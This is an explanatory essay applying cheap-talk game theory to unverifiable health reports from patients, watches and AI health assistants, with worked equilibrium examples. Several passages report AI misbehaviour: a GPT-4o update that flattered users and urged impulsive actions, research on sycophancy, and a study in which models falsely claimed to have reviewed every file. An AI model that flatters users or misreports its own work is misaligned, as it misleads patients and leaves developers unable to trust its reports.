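# Unverifiable Health Reports and Cheap Talk: How Far to Believe Patients, Wearables and AI Health Assistants

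## Health reports that the recipient cannot check

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, *cheap talk* is communication that the sender loses nothing by sending, that binds nobody and that the listener cannot check. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) applied the idea to firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one of them. Much of what people, devices and AI systems report about health also fits this description. For example, a patient rates a pain at eight out of ten, a watch records six hours of sleep, or an AI health assistant answers a question about a drug and adds that it is confident. Somebody then acts on the report, usually without being able to check it.

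In the theory, a *sender* knows a fact, called the *state*, that a *receiver* does not. The sender reports on it, and the receiver hears the report and acts.

| Report | Sender | Receiver | State | Action that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My pain is 8 out of 10" | Patient | Doctor or benefits office | How severe the pain is | An appointment, a prescription, a payment |
| "6 hours asleep, 4,200 steps" | Watch, together with its wearer | Wearer, doctor, insurer or AI assistant | How long the wearer slept, how much the wearer walked | A change of routine or treatment, sometimes a reward |
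| "I am confident", "I followed your instructions" | AI health assistant | Patient or developer | How reliable the answer is, what the assistant did | The patient takes the advice or seeks another opinion; the developer releases the model or retrains it |

### Where interests agree and where they part

Pain is the hardest case to check. The US FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development Glossary* defines a *patient-reported outcome* as a measurement based on a report that comes directly from the patient, without interpretation by a clinician or anyone else. An observer can record wincing and a laboratory can measure a molecule, but according to the FDA, only the patient's own report can measure the severity of pain. Better scanners would not obviously change this. When the International Association for the Study of Pain revised its definition of pain for the first time since 1979, it noted that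 activity in sensory neurons is not enough to infer pain, and that others should respect a person's report of it. This is sound advice on how to treat a patient, but it does not help a doctor with thirty requests and ten appointments decide whom to see first.

Patient and doctor both want the pain treated, and neither wants a dangerous drug given for a trivial complaint. Their interests conflict over scarce things such as an early appointment, a particular prescription or a disability payment. *Choreographing Triage* (Brenman, Spitters and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflict, drawing on some 600 hours of observation in three English general practices. In one practice, a triage doctor sorting incoming requests by urgency could handle more than 300 a day. Patients described learning to use phrases such as "complex patient", or to attach photographs, when they wanted an urgent or face-to-face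 appointment. The doctors were wary of such language. One took a graphic description of vomiting blood as a test of whether the doctor would call back. The study does not establish how many of these patients exaggerated, and most of those interviewed went to great lengths to avoid looking like timewasters, which gave them a reason to understate their symptoms.

*Bias*, written *b*, is the distance between the action the sender wants and the action that is best for the receiver. If the doctor's best treatment matches the true severity of the pain, and the patient wants the treatment suited to pain one point worse, then *b* is 1. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the same measure for a job applicant of ability *t* who would most like the employer to believe *t + b*. She wants higher pay but does not want to be given a job she cannot do. A patient often has a similar reason not to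 report the top of the scale, because ten out of ten may bring an unwanted ambulance or drug.

Bias in a health report depends on the situation as much as on the person. A patient who overstates a pain score to a triage doctor has little reason to do so in a private symptom diary.

A watch senses movement and pulse at the wrist, and its software turns these signals into steps and hours of sleep. The watch has no interests of its own, but the people who wear and make it do. Someone who checks last night's sleep out of curiosity is in effect both sender and receiver, so the bias is zero and only measurement error matters. If an insurer pays for steps, the wearer gains from a high count whether or not they walked. The manufacturer decides how the software classifies doubtful minutes, and would like customers to keep wearing the device.

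An AI health assistant is a language model, which developers train on large amounts of text and then adjust by rewarding some answers over others. Its "interests" are shorthand for the behaviour that this training has favoured. A correct and useful answer usually both earns reward and helps the patient, but an agreeable or confident answer can earn approval without being right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether users like an answer among the things the company considers when it sets rewards, alongside correctness, helpfulness and safety. An April 2025 update to its model GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the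 added signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had previously held this tendency in check.

Researchers disagree about how much of this bias comes from approval. *Sycophancy* is a model's habit of affirming whatever the user believes, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences increases it when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the answers that score well. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks at every major stage of training. Before preference training began, when the models had only learned to predict text and to imitate example answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models were small, and none was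 a commercial assistant with live user ratings, so the result does not rule out an effect from OpenAI's thumbs-up signal. Still, removing approval from the rewards would probably leave much of the bias in place. For a patient asking whether a lump is harmless, the origin of the bias matters less than its direction, which is towards the answer the patient hopes for.

### False, mistaken and vague

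A report can mislead without anybody lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) distinguishes lies from inaccuracies by comparing a speaker's statement, the speaker's belief and the truth. Speakers lie when they say something they don't believe so that the listener will accept it, and they are inaccurate when what they believe is untrue. A patient whose pain is a four but who writes eight has made a false report. A patient who sincerely remembers last month's pain as worse than it was has made a mistaken one, and so has a watch that counts an hour of reading in bed as sleep. A report such as "It's bad, and it comes and goes" is vague without being false or mistaken. It fits so many states that the doctor learns little from it.

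It is hard to define what an AI model believes. Ren and colleagues treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions that don't push it to deceive. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that in some cases researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a system assesses to be true, and that honesty then has no operational definition. An *AI self-report*, a model's statement about its own confidence, accuracy, conduct or internal state, may also be wrong because the model predicts itself badly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes a test in which models forecast their own behaviour on nine evaluations. The forecasts barely correlated with the behaviour (0.04). Showing a model the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did as well, at 0.28.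 So when an assistant states that it would speak up if it were unsure, the statement may describe AI assistants in general and reveal very little about that particular assistant.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models' accounts of their own work against logs, so its findings do not depend on believing them. Twelve models were given sets of files to review and asked what their review had covered. In 67.9% of runs the model did not open every file, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews the model explicitly claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap, which can also mislead. The tasks were software and document reviews, so the percentages do not carry over to medicine, but a health assistant might well make the same type of claim,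 such as "I have gone through all your records."

### Claims with something behind them

That sentence is cheap talk to the patient, who sees only the reply, but a developer with the log can check whether it is true. Whether a report can be checked therefore depends on who receives it.

Some claims cannot be proved but take time, money or effort to make, and economists study these as signalling. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, defines cheap talk as the special case of signalling in which the message itself has no effect on anyone's payoff. Spending a morning in a waiting room is evidence of a patient's need in a way that ticking a box on an online form is not, because the patient has to give up the morning. But such a burden sorts patients correctly only if it is harder to justify for those who are less ill. Illness can reverse this, since the person who most needs to be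 at the surgery may be the least able to travel there.

Many health claims combine a part that can be proved with a part that cannot, and US disability law treats the two differently. Under the Social Security Administration's *How we evaluate symptoms, including pain*, an applicant's statements about pain cannot establish a disability alone. Medical signs or laboratory findings must show an impairment that could reasonably be expected to produce the pain. These findings can prove the impairment, but they leave a wide range of possible pain intensity, which remains a matter of report. The agency undertakes not to reject the report solely because the objective evidence fails to substantiate it, and instead weighs it against daily activities, medication and work history.

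Checking also takes effort, and a receiver's effort is limited. *Verification Required* (2026) models this as a game in which the sender's claims are only partly credible and the receiver chooses how to allocate its verification effort. Health insurance is one of its motivating cases. It cites a figure that 84% of insurers use AI agents to screen claims, while hospitals increasingly use language models to write them.

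### The assistant in the middle

Most of the theory concerns one sender and one receiver. An AI health assistant is both, in quick succession. In OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the company puts the number of people who bring health questions to ChatGPT at more than 300 million a week, and announces that US users can connect medical records and Apple Health, Apple's store for data from watches and fitness apps. The chain runs as follows:

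1. The patient types a symptom. The watch supplies sleep and activity through Apple Health, and a hospital system supplies diagnoses, medicines and test results.
2. The assistant, as receiver, has to decide how far to rely on each. It cannot examine the patient. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it, and that some of a device's own scores may not transfer.
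3. The assistant, now as sender, gives the patient an explanation or a recommendation, perhaps with a statement of how sure it is. The patient may carry a summary on to a doctor or a physical therapist.
4. The developer receives reports about the assistant: test scores, user ratings and, if it asks for them, the model's own accounts of what it did. On these it decides whether to release, retrain or withdraw the model.

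Errors pass down such a chain, and information about their source is lost along the way. An assistant may reasonably say it is confident about a drug interaction, given a medication list that still includes a drug the patient stopped taking in March. The patient hears that the assistant is confident, but not that its answer depends on that list. Incentives also carry over from one link to the next, though less predictably. OpenAI states that it does not train its foundation models on conversations that use connected health data. This closes one route by which patients' approval could shape the answers, but any bias the model acquired earlier in training remains.

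An AI-written summary for the doctor helps a patient who struggles to describe a real problem. One early user whom OpenAI quotes was glad to have better language for making a case to providers. But the triage doctors whom Brenman and colleagues observed were trying to judge need partly from wording, and it will be harder to tell patients apart by their wording if the same software polishes everyone's.

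### What a yes or a no is worth

*Informativeness* is how much a message reduces the receiver's uncertainty about the state. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 patients who ask a practice for a same-day appointment need one, so the doctor starts with a 20% probability that a patient is urgent. The request form asks whether the problem is severe, and 18 of the 20 urgent patients tick yes, as do 24 of the other 80. Of the 42 patients who tick yes, 18 are urgent, so a yes raises the probability to 43%. A no lowers it to about 3%, because 2 of the 58 patients who tick no are urgent.

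A common measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no fact is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the fact holds. The measure is zero when the receiver is certain and largest when the odds are even. Before the patient answers, it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Its average over the 42 yeses and 58 noes is 0.122, so the tick box removes about 24% of the doctor's uncertainty. The table keeps the urgent patients' answers fixed and varies only how many of the others tick yes.

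| Non-urgent patients (of 80) who tick yes | Chance of urgency after a yes | Chance of urgency after a no | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69% | 3% | 53% |
| 24 | 43% | 3% | 24% |
| 48 | 27% | 6% | 6% |
| 72 | 20% | 20% | 0% |

In the last row, both groups tick yes at the same rate, nine in ten, so the doctor learns nothing from the answer. The row above is in a way worse if the doctor gives same-day appointments only when the chance of urgency exceeds one in three. A yes there means a 27% chance, which is still informative but too low to get anyone an appointment. The 18 urgent patients who answered truthfully lose theirs because so many non-urgent patients also ticked yes.

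The example treats the rates of truth-telling as fixed, but in practice they depend on what the doctor does with the answers. If ticking yes reliably gets patients an appointment, they have a reason to tick it even when it is untrue. Farrell and Rabin argue that incentives can also make cheap talk believable. Sending a message has no direct consequences for the sender, but the receiver's response does, so a sender whom the wrong response would hurt has a reason to be truthful. A patient with a penicillin allergy will say so, and the doctor can believe it without a test. At the other extreme, if every patient wanted the same-day appointment whatever was wrong, the doctor would learn nothing from the tick box. Most health reports fall between these extremes, where, as Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982, imprecise messages can remain believable provided that the sender's bias is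 not too large. The question is then how much the receiver can learn for a given divergence of interests.

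## Theory: how much a sender with partly different interests can convey

Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that cheap talk works differently when people want the same outcome than when they want opposite ones. According to Wolitzky, the cases in between prompted Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, to build the model described here. They looked for *equilibria*, pairs of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own. Every equilibrium they found was a *partition equilibrium*, in which the sender divides the range of possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval the state lies in.

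### The model

Applications mostly use a simple version in which the state, *t*, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For a pain report, 0 is no pain and 1 is the worst imaginable, so three out of ten becomes 0.3. The doctor hears a message and chooses an action, *a*, a level of treatment on the same scale.

- The doctor's loss is (*a* − *t*)², which is smallest when the treatment matches the pain.
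- The patient's loss is (*a* − *t* − *b*)², which is smallest when the treatment exceeds the pain by the bias *b*.

Because errors are squared, doubling an error quadruples the loss. The message appears in neither formula, so the talk is "cheap." Both sides know *b* and how pain varies among patients, but only the patient knows *t*. Neither side can make a binding promise beforehand about how to report or how to respond.

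In the running example *b* is 0.1, or one point on the ten-point scale. A doctor who knows nothing about a patient does best to choose 0.5, and the expected loss is the variance of the state, 1/12 or about 0.083. The measure used above for the tick box, *p*(1 − *p*), is also a variance, so both examples use the same measure of informativeness.

### Why exact honesty unravels

Suppose patients report their pain exactly and the doctor believes them. A patient whose pain is 0.4 wants the treatment for 0.5 and can get it by saying 0.5. If the doctor notices and subtracts 0.1 from every report, the patient says 0.6. In general, as Farrell and Rabin point out, a sender who wants to seem *b* higher than the truth and faces a discount of *c* can add *b* + *c*. Replacing numbers with adjectives or faces on a chart would not help if every level of pain still had its own message, because the patient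 at 0.4 could send the one that patients at 0.5 send.

This argument needs a slightly higher state for the sender to imitate. Wolitzky gives an example with only four possible states: 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. With a bias of 3/16, or about 0.19, a sender at 0 gets closer to their ideal action by claiming to be at 0.25. The false claim leaves a gap of 1/16, and honesty leaves a gap of 3/16. With a bias of 0.1 the sender would be honest, because honesty falls 0.1 short of the ideal and the false claim would overshoot it by 0.15. In general, honesty requires the bias *b* to be no more than half the gap between neighbouring states. Some health facts come in steps like this, such as how many tablets someone took yesterday, but pain doesn't. Printing only four boxes on a form doesn't change that, because a patient whose pain falls between two boxes can round up.

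A report from a biased sender can still be worth something. Farrell and Rabin point out that a message can be informative without being precise. If the doctor only ever believes one of a few things about a patient, even the smallest possible exaggeration may be too big to be worth making.

### Where the boundaries fall

When patients can get either of two treatments depending on what they report, each patient prefers the one closer to *t* + *b*. Patients with pain below some level prefer the lower treatment, those above it prefer the higher one, and a patient exactly at that level is indifferent. Messages therefore sort patients into intervals of pain, so mild and severe cases cannot share a message that moderate cases avoid.

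The treatments must also be at least 2*b* apart. The boundary patient's ideal treatment is *b* above the boundary and halfway between the two treatments. The lower treatment cannot be above the boundary, because everyone who gets it has less pain than that. Half the gap between the treatments is therefore at least *b*. Only a limited number of treatments this far apart fit on the scale, so the number of useful messages is limited too.

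When all states are equally likely, a doctor who learns only the interval does best to choose its midpoint. The lengths of neighbouring intervals then follow in three steps:

1. Let the interval below a boundary have length *L* and the interval above it length *U*. The lower treatment is *L*/2 below the boundary and the upper treatment is *U*/2 above it.
2. The boundary patient wants a treatment *b* above the boundary. This is *L*/2 + *b* away from the lower treatment and *U*/2 − *b* away from the upper one.
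3. The patient is indifferent only if these distances are equal. Setting *L*/2 + *b* = *U*/2 − *b* gives *U* = *L* + 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. Messages reporting more pain have to be vaguer, because patients with slightly less pain would also send a precise one.

If the first interval has length *L*₁ and there are *N* intervals, their lengths add up to *N* × *L*₁ + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. This leaves room for a first interval only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the resulting formula for the largest possible number of intervals:

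*N* = −½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*), rounded up to a whole number.

### A pain report with a bias of 0.1

For *b* = 0.1 the formula gives 1.79, which rounds up to two intervals, with lengths 0.3 and 0.7. The patient can credibly say only whether the pain is below or above 0.3, and the doctor responds with 0.15 or 0.65.

| Pain | Treatment the patient wants | Distance from 0.15 | Distance from 0.65 | Message |
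|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Below 0.3 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Either |
| 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Above 0.3 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.35 | Above 0.3 |

The patient at 0.1 would like slightly more treatment than 0.15 but can get more only by jumping to 0.65, which is far too much, so the low message stays believable.

The doctor's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 0.083 without any information. Two vague messages from a biased patient therefore reduce the expected loss by 63%. Patients at 0.35 and 0.9 still get the same treatment, which is too much at 0.35 and too little at 0.9. A patient in very severe pain cannot distinguish it from lesser pain in words, because patients in less pain would soon start using any words that worked.

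### How much bias is too much

The table gives the partition with the most intervals for several values of *b*. Hasani Balyani and colleagues include 0.01 and 0.04 in their benchmark, and *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) works through the case *b* = 0.05.

| Bias *b* | Intervals | Boundaries | Doctor's expected loss | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
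| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 | 84% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 | 0% |

The same number of intervals can convey different amounts of information. Biases of 0.1 and 0.2 both allow two intervals, but at 0.2 the lower one covers only the tenth of patients with the least pain. The other nine-tenths all send the same message, so the doctor learns much less than at 0.1. With two intervals, the lower one has length ½ − 2*b*, which reaches zero when *b* is 0.25. At that bias or above, the doctor can learn nothing from what patients say, even though both sides still agree that worse pain deserves more treatment.

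The threshold of 0.25 is a quarter of the range over which the doctor is uncertain. If the doctor can already tell from an injury that the pain lies between 0.5 and 0.8, the range is only 0.3 wide. A bias of 0.1 is a third of that range, which is over the threshold, so the patient's words add nothing. A patient with the same interests can therefore be believable to a doctor who knows nothing about the case but not to one who has examined the injury. The second doctor still makes better decisions, with an expected loss of 0.0075 compared with 0.031 for the first, because the examination narrowed the range more than the patient's words could have.

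### An assistant with two grades of confidence

The same numbers apply to an AI health assistant that reports its own confidence. The state is the chance that its answer is right, and the action is how heavily the patient relies on that answer, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (acting on it without a second opinion). The patient does best when reliance equals the chance that the answer is right. Suppose training has given the assistant a bias of 0.1 towards too much reliance.

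In equilibrium, such an assistant can credibly offer only two grades of confidence, such as "I'm not sure" and "I'm confident". The patient responds to the first with reliance of 0.15 and to the second with 0.65. An answer with a 35% chance of being right gets the same grade as one with a 95% chance. Stating "87% confident" would add nothing, because an assistant with this bias would also have a reason to say that when the true chance was 77%.

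Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk is the right model for language-model advisers, because the adviser speaks after seeing the relevant information and cannot commit to a reporting policy that outsiders can verify. Experiments would have to test whether language models really coarsen their messages in this way. The calculation also assumes that every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which would describe a poor assistant. If the patient already knows that the assistant's answers are between 80% and 100% reliable, the range is only 0.2 wide, and the bias must be below 0.05 for even two grades to be credible. So an assistant that becomes more accurate but no less biased may no longer be able to tell the patient credibly which of its answers are less reliable. The patient has less need to know this when the assistant is more accurate, but a wrong answer about a drug dose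 still matters.

### Babbling, and why there are several equilibria

Suppose the doctor ignores what patients say and gives everyone a treatment of 0.5. Patients then have no reason to choose their words carefully, and if their words are unrelated to their pain, the doctor is right to ignore what they say. This *babbling* equilibrium exists at every level of bias, including zero. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd when interests agree and people share a language. They argue that listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

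There is an equilibrium for every number of intervals from one up to the maximum. With *b* = 0.04 the maximum is four, and the equilibria with one, two, three and four intervals remove 0%, 73%, 83.8% and 84.2% of the uncertainty. The fourth interval adds so little because it only separates out the 1% of patients with the least pain.

When states are equally likely and losses are squared, this follows directly from the formula, since a bias small enough for four intervals is small enough for three. The general case is harder to prove. In their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that partition equilibria exist, gave a counterexample and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds. Wolitzky places the error in the step from an equilibrium with some number of intervals to one with one fewer.

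Equilibria can also differ only in vocabulary. Gordon and colleagues observe that people in Paris and Warsaw use different words for "white" but apply them to the same houses. This is harmless if the listener knows the language. Differences in which patients get which treatment are troublesome, and the model alone doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur.

### Choosing among the equilibria

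Most applications of the model assume the equilibrium with the most intervals, because the doctor and patients who don't yet know how much pain they will have both expect to do best in it. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, find this reason weak, because patients who already know their pain disagree about which equilibrium is best. In the example with *b* = 0.1, a patient whose pain is 0.4 wants treatment of 0.5, which is the treatment everyone gets under babbling. Every patient with pain between about 0.23 and 0.48, a quarter of the total, would do better if the doctor ignored all reports.

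Chen and colleagues propose a criterion they call *no incentive to separate*. An equilibrium meets it if the sender in the lowest state, here a patient with no pain, does at least as well in the equilibrium as by proving that state. With *b* = 0.1, this patient wants treatment of 0.1. Babbling gives 0.5, which is 0.4 too much, while proof would give 0, which is only 0.1 too little. The patient would rather prove having no pain, so babbling fails the criterion. The equilibrium with two intervals meets it, because the patient gets 0.15, only 0.05 too much.

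In this version of the model, an equilibrium passes the criterion if its first interval is at most 4*b* long, and only the equilibrium with the most intervals does. With *b* = 0.04, the limit is 0.16. The three-interval equilibrium narrowly fails because its first interval is 0.173 long, while the four-interval one passes easily at 0.01. Babbling passes only when the bias is at least 0.25, where it is the only equilibrium.

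One reason to focus on the preferences of a patient without pain is that a claim to need less is easier to believe when senders generally want more. Chen and colleagues also give two formal arguments. In the first, they add a small chance that the sender is always honest and the receiver always believes what it hears. In the second, they add a small cost of lying. As these additions shrink to zero, the equilibria can converge only to ones that meet the criterion. Both arguments require that patients in more pain never send a lower message, and the second also requires that the doctor never responds to a higher message with less treatment. Without some restriction of this kind, the first argument can fail. The criterion is therefore well supported for a pain scale, where the order of the numbers is common knowledge, and less so for free conversation.

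A stricter test that Joseph Farrell proposed in 1993 rejects even the two-interval equilibrium. An equilibrium fails the test if some group of senders would gain from a new message, taken literally, that nobody outside the group would want to send. With *b* = 0.1, "my pain is above 0.63" is such a message. It would bring treatment of 0.82, which only patients above 0.63 prefer to 0.65. Chen and colleagues note that whenever this version of the model has more than one equilibrium, none of them passes Farrell's test, so the test cannot be used to choose between them.

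The new message would also soon lose credibility. Once patients in the worst pain switched to it, the old message "above 0.3" would come only from patients with pain between 0.3 and 0.63, and the doctor would lower the treatment for it to 0.47. Patients with pain as low as 0.54 would then prefer the new message.

Gordon and colleagues study this kind of adjustment in general. For example, with *b* = 0.1, suppose a form has three boxes, each covering a third of the pain scale, and patients at first tick them honestly. In each round, patients tick the box whose treatment suits them best, and the doctor then resets each box's treatment to match the average pain of the patients who ticked it.

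| Round | Pain of those who tick "mild" | Pain of those who tick "moderate" | Pain of those who tick "severe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0–0.33 | 0.33–0.67 | 0.67–1 |
| 1 | 0–0.23 | 0.23–0.57 | 0.57–1 |
| 3 | 0–0.10 | 0.10–0.44 | 0.44–1 |
| 5 | 0–0.03 | 0.03–0.36 | 0.36–1 |
| 7 | Nobody | 0–0.32 | 0.32–1 |
| Eventually | Nobody | 0–0.30 | 0.30–1 |

By the seventh round "mild" has gone out of use, and the other two boxes are close to the two-interval equilibrium. Gordon and colleagues prove that in this version of the model such adjustment always leads to the equilibrium with the most intervals, provided there are enough messages and both sides agree on which are higher. They also show that with an upward bias only the highest messages remain in use. These results give a second reason to expect as much communication as the bias allows, and suggest that a third box on the form would not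 give the doctor a third grade of information for long.

### Right on average, wrong in particular

At the end of that process, a patient with hardly any pain ticks "moderate", and the doctor, who has learned which patients tick that box, responds with 0.15. Every patient exaggerates, but patients as a group get no extra treatment. Three in ten get 0.15 and seven in ten get 0.65, so the average treatment is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.5, which is also the average pain. The two averages are equal in every equilibrium of this version, because the doctor always chooses the average pain of the patients who send a given message, and the weighted average of those choices is the average pain of all patients.

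The patients' bias therefore hurts the patients themselves. Wolitzky shows that with squared losses the sender's expected loss equals the receiver's plus *b*², which in the example is 0.031 + 0.01 = 0.041. If all patients could bind themselves to report exactly, the doctor's loss would fall to zero and theirs to 0.01, so they would gain as much as the doctor. But each patient, once believed, would do better by overstating a little, so good intentions alone are not enough to make the group report exactly.

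The doctor avoids systematic error only by knowing the bias and the spread of pain among patients. A locum who takes "severe" to mean the top third of the scale would choose 0.83 for patients whose average pain is 0.65. A doctor who knows the bias and the spread would choose 0.65, which is right on average but still produces large errors for individuals. The patient at 0.35 gets 0.30 too much, and the patient at 0.9 gets 0.25 too little.

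### Lies and honest people

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) shows that senders can play any equilibrium of the Crawford–Sobel model without lying, so the model doesn't predict lies even though it involves a conflict of interest. In the pain example, each patient could truthfully say only whether their pain is above or below 0.3. The same equilibrium also works with false statements. If patients above 0.3 all claimed the worst pain imaginable, a doctor who knew the custom would still respond with 0.65, so every patient's treatment and everyone's loss would stay the same.

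This is because messages in the basic model get their meaning only from how senders use them. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, remark that the notion of deception has no content in a closely related model. The exaggeration in the three-box example appeared only because Gordon and colleagues' assumption gives the boxes a fixed order. The basic model does rule out complete candour. Sobel notes that in every equilibrium there is some chance that the sender does not tell the whole truth.

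True statements can also do harm, which checking statements for falsehood would miss. Sobel calls a message *damaging* if another available message would have led the receiver to a better decision. A patient whose pain is 0.35 and who truthfully says "above 0.3" gets 0.65, which is 0.30 too much. The false statement "below 0.3" would have led to 0.15, which is only 0.20 too little. For every patient between 0.3 and 0.4, a tenth of the total, the lie would have served the doctor's aim better than the truth.

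The model also doesn't predict what percentage of patients are honest. Its senders tell the truth only when doing so serves their interests. Farrell and Rabin concede that people seem to lie less than this implies. Economists can add a share of senders who are always honest, as Chen and colleagues do, but they then have to choose the share themselves. A survey in which one patient in five admits to exaggerating would therefore neither confirm nor refute the model. The model predicts that the receiver's actions follow the true state less closely as the sender's bias grows, so a real test would measure how closely they follow it in situations with different biases.

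## Theory: what a second source, a cost of lying or a second audience changes

In the basic model, the doctor relies only on what the patient says, lying carries no penalty, and nobody else hears the report. Real health reports usually differ from this in at least one way. Each difference changes how much the receiver can believe, sometimes reducing it.

### A doctor who also examines the patient

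Schottmüller (2013), in *Cost incentives for doctors*, studies a patient who reports symptoms to a doctor, who also examines the patient. The patient is fully insured and wants the best treatment whatever it costs. The doctor either wants the same or also considers the cost, and their interests conflict only in the second case.

His example has three diseases. A and B each affect 40% of patients, and the other 20% have C, which amounts to being healthy.

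| Treatment | Cost | Benefit in A | Benefit in B | Benefit in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive | 5 | 8 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| Moderate | 3 | 4 | 9 | 9.6 |
| None beyond the visit | 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Neither the patient nor the doctor knows what the disease is. The patient feels strong or mild pain, and the doctor finds a normal or an unusual heartbeat. The next table shows the resulting treatment in three situations. Its last row gives welfare, which is the average benefit minus cost.

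| Pain and heartbeat | Share of patients | Disease | Doctor ignores cost | Doctor weighs cost, patients honest | Doctor weighs cost, patients not believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, unusual | 32% | A | Intensive | Intensive | Intensive |
| Mild, unusual | 32% | B | Intensive | Moderate | Intensive |
| Strong, normal | 16% | A or B | Intensive | Intensive | None |
| Mild, normal | 20% | C | None | None | None |
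| Welfare | | | 4.88 | 5.30 | 4.50 |

A doctor who ignores cost wants what the patient wants, so patients report honestly. A cost-conscious doctor would do even better if patients stayed honest, because those with disease B would then get the moderate treatment. But patients with mild pain, who have B with probability 8/13 and C with probability 5/13, benefit from exaggerating. An honest report gets them the moderate treatment or none, with an expected benefit of 9.38, while claiming strong pain gets them the intensive treatment whatever their heartbeat, with an expected benefit of 9.51. They therefore claim strong pain, and the doctor learns nothing from that claim and has to rely on the heartbeat alone.

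Welfare then falls to 4.50. (Schottmüller prints 4.82, but the terms of his sum add up to 4.50.) Spending falls from 4.20 to 3.56 per patient, but the health benefit falls by more, from 9.08 to 8.06. The whole loss falls on the 16% of patients with strong pain and a normal heartbeat, who tell the truth but get nothing because the examination doesn't confirm their reports. If fewer than about 3% of patients had disease C, even the saving would disappear, because a doctor who couldn't tell patients apart would give everyone the intensive treatment.

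A better examination can reverse the result. If a scan identified the disease outright in more than 42% of cases and failed in the rest, the cost-conscious doctor in this example would achieve higher welfare than one who ignored costs. Schottmüller proves the general version, that taking costs into account raises welfare if the doctor's own information is good enough, the patient's is poor enough, or treatment is expensive enough for the savings to outweigh the lost information. On this reasoning, a trauma surgeon with an X-ray can consider costs without lowering welfare, but a general practitioner who depends on the patient's account may not be able to.

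Schottmüller also shows that a health system should give doctors less than the full incentive to save money. A doctor who weighs costs fully is already making the best use of the available information, so giving cost slightly less weight does almost no direct harm. It also narrows the conflict with the patient, so the doctor gets better information. Doctors may find it hard to convince patients that they give cost a low weight, because a doctor can always attribute a cheaper treatment to what the examination showed. He suggests reading the Hippocratic oath as an attempt to commit doctors to that low weight. Charging patients part of the cost also narrows the conflict by giving them a reason to save, but it exposes them to the financial risk that insurance is meant to remove.

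### When the doctor is the sender

*The physician–patient relationship as a game of strategic information transmission* (De Jaegher and Jegers, 2001) reverses the roles, so that the doctor knows which treatment the patient needs and gains from selling the expensive one. *The Value of Private Patient Information in the Physician-Patient Relationship* (De Jaegher, 2012) restates the model in full and extends it.

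In an invented example, 20 of every 100 patients need an expensive treatment and 80 need a cheap one. Compared with no treatment, the expensive one is worth 1 to patients who need it and −1 to those who don't. The doctor earns 100 from the expensive treatment and 30 from the cheap one. In equilibrium, the doctor recommends the expensive treatment to all 20 patients who need it and to 20 of the 80 who don't. A recommendation of the expensive treatment is then right half the time, so patients are indifferent between accepting and refusing it. They refuse it 70% of the time, so recommending it earns the doctor 30 on average, the same as recommending the cheap one.

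The doctor stays partly honest because patients can refuse both treatments. If they had to choose one, the doctor would always recommend the expensive one and the advice would be worthless. The same reasoning would apply to an AI health assistant whose owner sold treatments, if its users could go elsewhere.

In De Jaegher's model, patients can end up worse off if they have a little information that the doctor can't see, even though being better informed might seem to make them harder to exploit. The table continues the example.

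| How often the patient's own information is right | Patients told they need the expensive treatment, among those who don't |
|---|---|
| No information | 25% |
| 60% | 38% |
| 65% | 46% |
| 75% | 8% |

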